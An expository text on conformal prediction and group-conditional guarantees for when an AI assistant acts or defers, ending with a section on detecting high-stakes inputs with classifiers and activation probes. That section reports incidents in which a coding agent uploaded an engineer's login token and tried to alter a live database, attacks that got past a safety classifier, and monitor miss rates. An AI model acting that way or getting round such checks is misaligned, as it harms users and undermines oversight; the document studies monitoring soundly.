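In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive the impossibility theorem from hypothesis-testing results much older than conformal prediction. A test uses data to determine whether to reject a hypothesis. Its level is the highest probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting it when a stated alternative is true.

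Any prediction set amounts to a hypothesis test applied to each candidate outcome. For a new patient with features x, the method fills in a candidate outcome y, tests whether the completed data could have come from one of the permitted distributions, and keeps y if the test doesn't reject. Coverage of at least 1−α means the test has level at most α. The interval is short only if the test has enough power to reject implausible values of y.

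Tibshirani and colleagues then choose an alternative that a useful test should reject. The calibration data come from P, the new patient has features x, and the new outcome is drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible values, regardless of P. But the permitted distributions include one that matches P at every other input and makes the outcome uniform at x. Since x has probability zero, calibration data from that distribution are distributed exactly like data from P. The alternative is therefore one of the null hypotheses, which the test may reject with probability at most α, so the test's power against it is at most α.

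The average length of the prediction set at x is therefore at least 1−α times the length of the whole range. If blood pressure could rise by up to 50 mmHg or fall by up to 100 mmHg, the patient's 98% interval would have to be at least 147 mmHg long on average. When the range is infinite, applying the same argument to longer and longer finite pieces shows that the average length is infinite.

Unlike the textbook proof, this one adds no anomaly to the inputs and needs no limit as ε shrinks. It also rests on a general inequality, which Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. Under this inequality, the power of a test is at most its level plus the total variation distance between the hypothesis and the alternative, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event.

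That inequality is useful for the running example, whose requests are pieces of text and so not strictly continuous, since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. Suppose an exact request has probability p. Changing what happens on that request alters the distribution of n calibration examples by at most np, so by the argument above, the probability of acting on it is at most α + np. If α = 2%, n = 999 and p is one in a million, the limit is about 2.1%. In practice, then, the theorem applies to any input that is unlikely to appear in the calibration set.

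### Assumptions that escape the theorem

With finitely many types of input, a guarantee at every input is possible. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough to set a separate threshold for each type, using only the calibration examples of that type. If a type never appears in the calibration set, its threshold is infinite, and the method returns every outcome or, in the act-or-ask case, defers. The method is therefore practical only if each type recurs often. A designer can arrange this by describing inputs coarsely, for example by recording only a patient's sex and decade of age. But the guarantee then applies to each combination of sex and decade, averaged over everything the description leaves out.

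A second escape is to assume a particular form for the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues use ordinary linear regression as their example. Suppose the average outcome is a linear function of the features, and the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere. The standard prediction interval is then

prediction ± t × σ̂ × √(1 + h(x)),

where σ̂ is the estimated size of the noise, t comes from Student's t distribution, and h(x) reflects how unusual the features x are compared with those in the data. The interval has coverage of exactly 1−α at every x, even far from any example, and with a finite amount of data. Unusual patients simply get wider intervals.

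The guarantee for unusual patients holds only if the relationship is still a straight line where they are and the noise is no larger there. Lei and Wasserman point out that intervals based on a parametric model are valid only if the model is correct. The term h(x) accounts for error in estimating the slope of the line, but not for the possibility that the relationship bends.

Smoothness is a weaker assumption. If the distribution of outcomes changes only gradually between nearby inputs, nearby examples can replace the missing examples at x. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), the preprint of Lei and Wasserman's paper, develops a method that guarantees coverage within each of a set of local regions without any assumptions. Under regularity conditions on the density, the method's coverage at individual inputs also approaches the target as the amount of data grows. *Conformal Prediction*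 (2020), a review of the field, describes the local guarantee as a halfway point between marginal and conditional coverage.

That last claim is asymptotic, so it does not contradict the theorem. *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (2019) defines asymptotic conditional coverage as convergence to the required level as the sample size increases. This definition fixes the distribution first, and if that distribution is smooth, the method will eventually have enough data around almost every input. The impossibility proof instead starts from a fixed number of examples and then picks an anomaly too small for that many examples to reveal. The asymptotic result is therefore not enough for a designer with 999 examples, who needs to know what holds at that sample size. Lei and Wasserman made the same complaint about earlier nonparametric methods, calling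 their finite-sample behaviour unclear.

### Are real distributions smooth enough?

The theorem shows only that no method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions. It doesn't show that ordinary intervals fail at particular inputs, and in the example with constant normal noise they work for everybody. One could also object, with some justification, that the distributions in the theorem's proof never occur in practice. Patients aged 61 years and three months respond to a drug much like patients aged 61 years and four months, and no isolated patient's blood pressure is bound to fall by 500 mmHg.

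To turn smoothness into a guarantee, however, the designer has to specify which inputs count as close together and how quickly the error rate can change between them. Age and dose provide a reasonable scale for blood pressure, but a scale for requests to an assistant is harder to find. "Pay the supplier £4,000" and "Pay the supplier £40,000" differ by one character, but only the second might need a director's approval, and an assistant that doesn't know this will get one right and the other wrong. The same can happen with two chest X-rays that differ only in whether a chest tube is visible.

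The assumption is difficult to check where it matters, in regions with few calibration examples. Where examples are plentiful, the designer can compare neighbouring inputs and see whether errors change gradually. But about 37% of calibration sets of 999 examples contain nothing from a region that holds 100 of the 100,000 requests, and about 90% contain nothing from a region that holds ten. The designer could not use those sets to detect a sharp change in the error rate inside the missing region.

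Even when there are examples nearby, averaging their errors gives a biased estimate of the error rate at the input of interest if the true rate there is different. According to *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023), confidence intervals of this kind are hard to construct because this bias is hard to measure. Measuring it directly would require repeated observations at the input itself, and with continuous inputs there are none.

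*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) gives a related impossibility result for confidence intervals around the average outcome at a given input. When inputs are continuous, any interval that is valid for every distribution stays wider than some positive limit, however much data there is. If the outcome is coded as 1 when the proposed action would be wrong and 0 otherwise, its average at an input is the error rate there. Without further assumptions, a designer therefore can't measure the error rate at individual inputs to any desired precision, let alone confirm that it varies smoothly.

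Smoothness is still a reasonable assumption. It is probably close to the truth for many physical measurements, and a designer who rejected it would have to give up most of statistics. But it is best supported where examples are dense, which is where the system needs it least. With about ten large payments among 999 calibration requests, a claim about the error rate at each kind of payment would rest mostly on how the assistant behaves on requests other than payments.

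The designers know without consulting the calibration data that large payments exist and are dangerous. If they specify large payments as the region to protect in advance, they no longer have to protect every region of the same size, and they can bound the average error rate inside that region without assuming smoothness.

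## What can be guaranteed for groups named in advance?

To guarantee an error rate within a group named in advance, the designer divides the possible inputs into groups and calibrates each group using only its own data. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration, after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles.

### A separate threshold for each cell

In the running example, two cells are enough: large payments and everything else. The act-or-ask rule then works as follows:

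1. Fix the cells before looking at any calibration outcome.
2. Sort the calibration examples into cells, and let n_k be the number in cell k.
3. For each cell, take the largest threshold λ_k for which (calibration errors in the cell + 1)/(n_k + 1) ≤ α. If there is none, the system defers on everything in that cell.
4. When a new request arrives, find its cell and apply that cell's threshold.

Prediction sets work in the same way, with the ⌈(1−α)(n_k+1)⌉-th smallest score in the cell as the threshold.

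Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that the guarantee then holds within each cell. Suppose the new request and 60 of the calibration examples are large payments. Shuffling these 61 payments among themselves doesn't change which positions hold large payments, and by exchangeability it doesn't change the joint distribution either. The 61 payments are therefore exchangeable, and the original proof applies to them alone, so the chance of a wrong unassisted action on a new large payment is at most α.

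The table compares this with the two approaches from earlier sections. It gives the highest expected number of wrong actions in 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are large payments.

| Method | Wrong payments allowed | Wrong actions allowed in total | Fewest calibration examples at which the system can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, α = 2% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 49 |
| One threshold, α = 0.02% (protects every region of 1%) | 20 | 20 | 4,999 |
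| Separate thresholds, α = 2% in each cell | 20 | 2,000 | 49 in each cell |

Naming the region cuts the number of wrong payments allowed from 1,000 to 20 without making the assistant more cautious about routine requests. The designer can also choose a stricter α for one cell. At 0.2%, the guarantee would allow two wrong payments, but the assistant would need at least 499 calibration payments before it could make any payment alone.

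A random calibration set of 999 requests contains only about ten large payments, so the assistant would defer on every large payment. But the designer can collect past large payments separately and in any number, provided they are representative of future ones, because the proof compares large payments only with each other. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds if large payments become twice as common next year, as long as the payments themselves are of the same sort.

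### Why the cells must be fixed first

The proof requires cells that don't depend on the calibration outcomes. Suppose a designer runs the assistant on the calibration set, finds 40 mistakes, and draws a tiny cell around each one. The large remaining cell then contains no calibration errors, so the rule lets the assistant act on everything in it. But the assistant will keep making mistakes at the same rate, and almost all of the new ones will fall in the large cell.

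The designer may use the training data to choose the cells, because calibration examples play no part in that choice. Rafe and Das (2026) point out in *CHOIR*, a study of road crashes, that even a nonsensical partition gives a valid guarantee in each cell. A poor choice reduces efficiency, through wider prediction sets or more deferral, and may leave the dangerous inputs mixed in with harmless ones. Finding those inputs beforehand is a separate problem.

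Within each group, the guarantee is still an average. If payments to new suppliers make up 2% of large payments, the assistant could get every one of them wrong and still meet its 2% error target for large payments.

Each cell's long-run miss rate also depends on which examples happen to be drawn for its calibration set. With 49 independent examples and a 98% target, about 8% of calibration sets produce prediction sets with a long-run miss rate above 5%. With 20 such cells, the chance that at least one exceeds that rate is 82%. Rafe and Das therefore warn against reading separate guarantees as one joint guarantee. A designer who wants 95% confidence that all 20 long-run miss rates are at most 2% needs at least 297 examples per cell.

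### Injuries in Texas crashes

Rafe and Das tested separate thresholds on police records of 4.04 million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2023. The records give each driver's injury on a five-level scale, from no injury to death. People in the same crash tend to have related injuries, which would break exchangeability, so they sampled one driver per crash. Their seven models ranged from the ordered logit, a standard regression for ranked categories, to a tabular foundation model, a neural network pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data.

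Each prediction set was a run of adjacent injury levels, and the target coverage was 90%. To build the sets, the researchers scored each level by the probability the model gave to all milder levels or to all more severe ones, whichever was larger. They divided drivers into four safety groups and fixed the division on the training data.

With one pooled threshold, every model reached 90% coverage overall, but covered motorcyclists or unrestrained drivers (those without a seat belt) at 86.8% or lower. The worst result came from a version of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, trained to give each injury level equal weight. Its prediction sets contained the recorded injury for only 37.4% of unrestrained drivers. By the α/π limit, coverage this low is compatible with 90% overall only if unrestrained drivers make up at most about 16% of the sample.

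As with the Alzheimer's forecasts, more data would not have closed these gaps. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides a group's coverage error into three parts: error in the learned score, sampling error in calibration, and a mismatch between the threshold that calibration estimates and the one that would give the group the intended coverage. The analysis assumes well-behaved score distributions, so it can help diagnose coverage gaps but does not provide an assumption-free guarantee. It fits the Texas results, where the calibration sets were so large that sampling error can explain very little.

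When each safety group had its own threshold, coverage was between 89.8% and 90.7% in all 28 combinations of model and group. The smallest group had 8,386 calibration records. With that many, chance would typically shift coverage by about a third of a percentage point, so a shortfall of 0.2 points from the 90% target is unremarkable.

The group guarantees made the sets much wider. For motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers, the sets contained an average of 3.6 to 4.6 of the five levels, depending on the model and group. A system that acted alone only when its set contained a single level would have to defer on most of these drivers.

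A more complex model didn't help much, since the sets from the ordered logit were within 0.03 levels of the narrowest. Rafe and Das also show that, for a given score, each group's own quantile is the lowest threshold that reaches the target in that group. Narrower sets would therefore need a better score or more informative records. The records may be part of the problem, since studies that matched police reports to medical files found that the two agreed on the injury level only about half the time.

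The guarantee covers drivers drawn at random from the same completed records. It doesn't extend to other counties or later years, and Rafe and Das advise against using a statewide threshold in small rural counties without local calibration data. They also derive a bound on errors weighted by severity, which a later section discusses.

### Grouping cases by outcome

Cells can also depend on the outcome. For example, a designer might want the system to send a human most cases in which acting would be catastrophic, whatever their inputs. The proof for cells still works, because shuffling examples within a cell is harmless however the cell is defined. In practice, though, the system doesn't know the outcome of a new case, so it can't look up which cell the case belongs to.

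For prediction sets, Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this by trying each possible label. They compare the new case's score under that label with the scores of calibration examples that truly have the label, and keep the label unless the new score is unusually high among them. If a label has fewer than about 1/α calibration examples, the set always includes it. Singh and colleagues set their separate class thresholds this way.

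The act-or-ask version needs only one comparison. Suppose reviewers have gone through the calibration requests and marked those on which acting alone would have been catastrophic, such as paying a forged invoice. Let m be the number of marked requests. The designer takes the largest λ for which

(marked requests with estimated risk at or below λ + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α,

and applies this threshold to every new request. If the new request is also one on which acting would be catastrophic, it is exchangeable with the marked ones, so the chance that the assistant acts on it is at most α. The designer can combine this with the ordinary rule by using the lower of the two thresholds.

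Suppose that acting would be catastrophic on 100 of the 100,000 requests. The marginal guarantee allows the assistant to act on all 100. With α = 2%, the outcome-conditional guarantee allows it to act on at most two of them in expectation. Nobody has to know which requests these are, and some may look entirely routine.

The main obstacle is getting enough calibration examples. With α = 2%, the designer needs at least 49 marked requests. If only one request in 1,000 is of this kind, finding 49 by random sampling means labelling about 49,000 requests. Reviewers must also be able to recognise a potential catastrophe that didn't happen.

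The guarantee also need not hold within any particular region. If forged invoices from long-standing suppliers make up 2% of potential catastrophes, the assistant could pay all of them without violating the guarantee. These may well be the cases where the risk score is most misleading.

How often the assistant defers depends on how well the risk score separates dangerous requests from safe ones. If the score can't separate them at all, deferring on 98% of the dangerous requests means deferring on about 98% of all requests. The guarantee would still hold, but the assistant would be nearly useless.

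### Groups that overlap

So far each case has belonged to exactly one cell. In practice groups overlap, since the same request can involve a large payment, come from a new employee and be written in French. The designer could make a cell for each combination of attributes, but the number of cells doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give 1,024 cells. At 49 examples per cell, the designer would need at least 50,176 calibration examples, and probably more because some combinations are rare.

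Barber and colleagues avoid the combinations by calibrating each group separately and using the most cautious threshold that applies. For a patient who is over 80 and diabetic, the doctor computes one interval width from the over-80s and another from the diabetics, and uses the wider. This can only raise coverage in either group, so both guarantees hold. The method also works for the assistant, which would use the lowest deference threshold among the groups that contain the request. But the method never balances one group against another. If many groups overlap, most cases get the threshold of their most difficult group, and the system becomes more cautious than any of the guarantees requires.

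Another method, which Duchi (2025) attributes to Jung and colleagues in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, fits a number for each group, all at the same time. The threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for the groups it belongs to. For example, the interval might start at plus or minus 7 mmHg for every patient, with 2 mmHg added for those over 80 and 3 mmHg for diabetics. A diabetic over 80 would then get plus or minus 12 mmHg.

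The method chooses these numbers by quantile regression. For each calibration example, it compares the threshold with the score:

- If the threshold is above the score, the penalty is α times the difference.
- If the threshold is below the score, the penalty is (1−α) times the difference.

Minimising the total penalty gives the fitted numbers the right coverage. If the number for diabetics rises slightly, the penalty increases by α for each diabetic whose score was covered and falls by 1−α for each one whose score was not. At the minimum these effects balance, so a share α of diabetics is uncovered. The same holds for every group on the list, whether or not the groups overlap.

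This needs one number per group instead of one per combination, but it guarantees nothing for a combination that isn't on the list. Diabetics over 80 could have poor coverage even if diabetics overall and people over 80 overall each meet the target. A designer worried about diabetics over 80 has to add them as a separate group.

Quantile regression can also set deference thresholds. The designer gives each calibration example a score of 0 if the proposed action was right and 1 minus the estimated risk if it was wrong. If the fitted threshold for a request is t, the assistant acts unassisted when the estimated risk is below 1−t. Every wrong unassisted action then has a score above t, so a limit on how often scores exceed their thresholds also limits how often the assistant takes a wrong action unassisted.

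### Exact coverage at a higher computing cost

Quantile regression is fitted to the calibration examples without the new case, so coverage on new cases tends to fall slightly short of the target, 1−α. Duchi suggests aiming for coverage of (1 + d/n)(1−α) in the fit, where d is the number of groups and n the number of calibration examples, but has no proof that this works. With 20 groups, 999 examples and a 98% target, the fit would have to aim for 99.96%. With 21 groups, it would have to aim for more than 100%, which is impossible. At a 98% target, the correction therefore requires an average of at least 49 examples per group, the same as the minimum for a separate cell.

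A method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès removes the shortfall. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) describes how it works when the class consists of group indicators. For each candidate outcome y for a new patient, the method adds the patient to the calibration data with outcome y, refits the quantile regression on all n+1 examples, and includes y in the prediction set if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold.

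When y is the true outcome, the n+1 examples are exchangeable and the fit leaves at most a fraction α of each group's examples uncovered. The new patient is equally likely to be any of these examples, so coverage averaged over calibration sets is at least 1−α in every listed group, for any number of examples. A randomised version achieves coverage of exactly 1−α.

Their guarantee also extends beyond groups. Coverage equals 1−α at almost every input exactly when

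E[w(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α))] = 0

for every bounded function w of the input. Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. No useful method can satisfy this for every w under every distribution, so Gibbs, Cherian and Candès require it only for a chosen class of functions. If w is 1 on large payments and 0 elsewhere, the condition concerns coverage of large payments. If w is 2 on large payments and 1 elsewhere, it concerns coverage in a population where payments count double. The class can also contain smooth functions, in which case the guarantee includes an error term that Duchi describes as typically small.

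The main drawback is computing time. Wen and colleagues estimate that one fit takes on the order of n^1.5 × G² operations for n calibration points and G groups, and each new case requires its own fit. With ten times as much calibration data, each fit would take about 32 times as long. Ordinary quantile regression needs only one fit, after which each threshold is a simple sum.

The guarantee from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès holds on average over calibration sets. Duchi notes that methods of this type can't give a general guarantee for the particular calibration set the designer has drawn. Ordinary quantile regression can give one for that set, but only up to an error term.

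### How much data do several groups need?

Duchi gives one version of that error term with an explicit constant, for d groups that don't overlap. With probability at least 1 − e^(−nt²) over the calibration draw, coverage in every group is at least

1 − α − (4/π) × (√((d/n) × ln(n/d)) + t),

where π is the group's share of inputs. Because the formula divides by π, rare groups have by far the weakest guarantee. With two groups, one of them the large payments, a designer who wants 95% confidence that coverage of payments falls at most ten percentage points short would need about a billion calibration examples.

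That is an extremely pessimistic bound. Duchi's sharper version allows groups to overlap and depends on the tolerated error rate α. Leaving out the term for the confidence level, the shortfall in a group is at most a constant times

√(α × (d ln n)/(πn)) + (d ln n)/(πn).

Duchi doesn't give the value of the constant. Setting it to 1 shows how the bound behaves, though the figures are not themselves guarantees. With a million calibration examples and α = 2%, the shortfall in percentage points would be:

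| Number of groups | Group holds 10% of inputs | Group holds 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

The bound depends on the ratio of πn, the expected number of calibration examples in the group, to the number of groups on the list. A tenfold increase in the number of groups therefore weakens the bound as much as a tenfold decrease in the group's size.

No method that includes an outcome when its score lies below a fitted threshold, or between two of them, can improve much on this rate. Duchi cites a lower bound by Areces and colleagues, which shows that if the guarantee has to hold for a class of functions with complexity d, some distribution makes the coverage error of any such method at least of order √(dα(1−α)/n). Quantile regression matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors, so its worst-case error is nearly as small as any such method can achieve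 (it is close to minimax optimal). Doubling d while keeping the error constant requires about twice as much data.

Knowledge of the population can reduce sampling error. In *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reweight the calibration examples to match known facts, such as a group's true share. Suppose the designer knows from company records that exactly 1% of requests are large payments. If the prediction sets miss every large payment and the overall target is 98%, the paper's large-sample formula implies that reweighting roughly halves the variance of long-run coverage. With 999 calibration examples, the standard deviation would fall from 0.44 to about 0.31 percentage points.

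The reweighted method makes overall coverage more predictable, but it uses only one threshold, so it would still miss every payment. Wang and colleagues extend the approach to quantile regression, where it can also make the coverage of listed groups less variable. However, the designer then loses the exact finite-sample guarantee and gets one that may fall short by an amount of order 1/√n.

### When a family of groups is too rich

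A designer may want to protect every region in a family, such as every age range or every neighbourhood of similar patients, without listing each region. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of such a family by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points the family can shatter. A family shatters a set if, for every subset, some region in the family contains all the points in that subset and none of the others in the set.

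Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2. An age range can include both a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old patient, either one alone, or neither. But with a third patient aged 70, no range includes the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old without the 50-year-old. In k dimensions, balls (sets of all points within some distance of a centre) have a VC dimension of k + 1. A list of m groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ m, so even 1,024 arbitrary groups have a dimension of at most 10.

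Suppose the designer wants to protect all regions in a family that hold at least a share δ of inputs. Barber and colleagues proved that if the family is simple enough, their most-cautious-threshold method produces intervals close to those it would produce if it knew the true distribution. The family's VC dimension must be below an unspecified constant times δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of examples. For regions of 1%, δn/(ln n)² is about 0.2 with 999 examples and about 7.5 with 100,000, so even a simple family needs a lot of data if the regions are small.

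They also show that if a family of groups is rich enough to shatter almost every set of 2n + 2 points, no method can do essentially better than running a marginal method at the error rate αδ, as in the previous section. This result assumes that the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. For independent draws, they can prove it only when the dimension is much larger than n².

With 999 calibration examples, the family of all balls is too rich once inputs have 1,999 dimensions. Language models commonly represent a piece of text by several thousand numbers. A designer who used these numbers to measure the similarity of requests, and asked for protection in every neighbourhood that holds 1% of them, could therefore expect little more than the crude solution. A wide range of families falls between the two results, and neither result determines what can be guaranteed for them.

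Wen and colleagues address a different practical problem: a group's examples may be scattered across several organisations. For instance, hospitals may each have a few relevant patients but be unable to share their records. In their method, each hospital sends a compact summary of its calibration scores for each combination of groups that occurs in its data. A central server weights the summaries to match the intended mix of patients and fits the thresholds. Compressing the summaries more reduces the data sent but weakens the coverage guarantee.

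The method still requires a finite list of groups fixed in advance. Wen and colleagues exclude unknown and newly emerging groups, which the designer would have to discover by other means. Until then, the guarantees for larger listed groups are such a group's only protection, and they provide none if the group is rare enough.

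## Can high-stakes inputs be identified beforehand?

Some high-stakes inputs can be identified beforehand. If the danger depends on a recorded field, such as the amount of a payment, a simple rule can identify every case. If it depends on context, the designer needs a detector, which will miss some of these inputs. Separate thresholds for each group don't prevent failures on a dangerous group that nobody defined, or on a dangerous request that the system puts in the wrong group.

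Designers can identify dangerous regions of the input space by asking experts to list hazards or by training a classifier to recognise high-stakes inputs. They can also search for subsets where the model often errs, or use a calibration method that learns its own partition of the inputs. Expert lists and classifiers can target harm directly, whereas searches and learned partitions usually target errors.

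### Hazard lists

Experts can go through each action a system can take and ask how it could go wrong and how much harm would follow. Chemical engineers do this formally in a hazard and operability study, where a team applies guide words such as "more" and "other than" to each step of a process. For an assistant that makes payments, "more" might lead the team to consider an amount with an extra zero, and "other than" a payment to the wrong supplier. The team can then turn these hazards into conditions that software can check, such as whether a payment exceeds £10,000.

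Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar list for Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In auto mode, a language-model classifier decides whether potentially harmful commands may run without the user's approval. It applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logs. Anthropic also keeps a record of incidents. In one, the agent uploaded an engineer's login token, and in another it tried to alter a live database.

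Listing high-stakes inputs beforehand requires people who know the system well, and preferably a record of past incidents. Such lists miss hazards that nobody thought of and actions that are dangerous only in some circumstances. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, because the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other.

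If a rule is based on a recorded field, the designer doesn't have to estimate how many cases it misses. For example, a rule that stops payments above £10,000 stops all of them, as long as the software checks the payment itself and not the wording of the request.

### Detectors trained on examples

Many dangers don't correspond to any field. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Because the model computes these anyway, running a probe takes roughly a millionth as much computation as running a separate language model as a monitor.

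The researchers needed thousands of labelled examples, so they had GPT-4o generate them. It first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, such as a chemical plant illegally dumping waste and a school composting project losing volunteers. It then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages and several tones. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They used the remaining messages, about 8,000, to train probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

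The researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and requests for harmful content. They again used GPT-4o to label the inputs, removed ambiguous cases and made each dataset half high-stakes and half low-stakes.

The best probe design had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on this unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random high-stakes example higher than a random low-stakes one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. But on the mental-health posts it did worse than almost all of them, and McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know why.

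However, a deployed detector has to use a particular threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them. Recall (the share of high-stakes inputs that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of routine inputs that it flags) are more informative here. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe had a recall of only 43%, and the best language-model monitor had a recall of 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes are better suited to use as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a further check.

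The probe could well perform worse on real traffic, which includes the borderline cases that the researchers removed. Even without those cases, two human raters agreed on only about 78% of a sample, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. The probe was also sensitive to wording. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". A dangerous request could score lower if it came after a harmless one, such as a request for a holiday itinerary.

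As few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes, which helps if a designer can find that many. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that probes can miss a kind of risk if nobody thinks to train one for it, so a trained detector has some of the same gaps as an expert list.

Work in 2026 has focused on making probes reliable outside their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and investigates four remedies. Adding an instruction after the user's message can also help probes on unfamiliar data, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) investigates which part of the instruction causes the improvement.

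Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retested the high-stakes task on data from McKenzie and colleagues, apparently the medical reports. The monitor combined a probe with a simple text classifier and had an AUROC of 0.957. Gao chose a threshold that would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. Recall was 64% at that threshold and 74% when the limit was raised to 10%.

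Recall was low partly because Gao had only 69 routine examples for setting the threshold. Certifying a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 59, and with 69 the threshold has to be the highest score among them. The false-alarm rate on test data was only 0.7%, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. More routine examples, which are usually easy to collect, would allow a less strict threshold.

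### What a detector guarantees

If the designer fixes the detector before calibration, flagged and unflagged requests form two ordinary cells, each with its own deference threshold. In the bound below, an error is a wrong unassisted action. A high-stakes error can happen in two ways:

- The detector flagged the request. The number of these errors is at most the number of all errors on flagged requests.
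- The detector missed the request. The number of these errors is at most the number of missed high-stakes requests, even if the system gets every one wrong.

Adding the two gives

P(high-stakes error) ≤ P(flagged) × P(error | flagged) + P(high-stakes and missed).

Calibration on flagged requests limits P(error | flagged), but the last term depends entirely on the detector.

Suppose no field identifies the 1,000 high-stakes requests in the running example, and the designers use a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 950 high-stakes requests and 4,950 of the 99,000 routine ones. In total, it flags 5,900 requests, or 5.9% of all requests, and leaves 50 high-stakes requests unprotected.

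With α = 2% for flagged requests, the guarantee allows an expected 118 errors among them, so the bound on high-stakes errors is 118 + 50 = 168. A single threshold for all requests would allow 1,000, and a rule that identified every high-stakes request would allow 20. The 118 is much higher than 20 because 84% of the flagged requests are routine, and all the permitted errors could fall on the other 16%.

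Lowering α to 0.2% for flagged requests reduces the bound to about 62, and deferring on all of them reduces it to 50. Reducing it further requires better recall, because the 50 missed requests make up only 0.05% of the unflagged ones, and a 2% guarantee can hold even if all 50 fail.

A recall of 95% is also optimistic. The table applies published detection rates to the running example. The detectors were built for different tasks, so the figures are only illustrative.

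| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | High-stakes requests missed | Share of all requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 95% | 5% | 50 | 5.9% |
| Best probe, McKenzie and colleagues | 43% | 1% | 570 | 1.4% |
| Best language-model monitor, same study | 55% | 1% | 450 | 1.5% |
| Combined monitor with a 5% limit, Gao | 64% | 0.7% | 358 | 1.3% |
| Claude Code's first filter, Anthropic | 93.4% | 8.5% | 66 | 9.3% |
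| Claude Code's full classifier, Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% | 170 | 1.2% |

Claude Code's first filter is fast and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage then rechecks the flagged commands. This removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous commands through.

False alarms accumulate when a detector checks every step of a task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps and a 64% chance over twenty. If the assistant took ten steps per request, the detector could flag about 40% of routine requests.

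Repeated approval prompts may make human reviewers less careful. In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and had to approve or reject the agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

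Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Still, the act-or-ask guarantee counts every deferral as harmless. If the assistant deferred on all 5,900 flagged requests, 4,950 of those deferrals would be false alarms, and a reviewer who got used to approving them might approve dangerous requests too.

### Estimating recall

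The 95% recall in the running example was an assumption. To measure the detector's actual recall, the designers need examples of high-stakes requests, which are rare. This is circular, because they wanted the detector to help them find such requests.

To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the designers need at least 59 independent high-stakes examples, and the detector has to flag every one. A test that allows one miss needs 93 examples. A detector with a true recall of 99% would still fail the 59-example test about 45% of the time. Finding 59 examples by random sampling means labelling about 5,900 requests if 1% of requests are high-stakes, and about 590,000 if one in 10,000 is.

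The designers can't save work by testing the detector on examples it has already flagged, since its recall on those is 100% by construction. Incident reports are also biased, because they contain only the dangers that somebody noticed.

Reviewers can also label a random sample of unflagged requests, which directly estimates the last term of the bound. In the running example, 50 of the 94,100 unflagged requests are high-stakes, or one in 1,882. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 59% of the time. If reviewers found none in 1,000, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 280 of the unflagged requests are high-stakes. To lower that limit to 50, they would have to label about 5,600 and find none.

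This is feasible when high-stakes requests make up 1% of the total. But if only ten in 100,000 were high-stakes, those 5,600 labels would still give a limit of about 50, five times the number that exist. The bound would then be vacuous for the high-stakes region, even if the detector had caught all ten.

Anthropic had the same shortage of examples, with only 52 real dangerous actions to test its classifier on, because collecting one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. The sample also came from actions that an employee had rejected or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it excludes dangers that nobody noticed.

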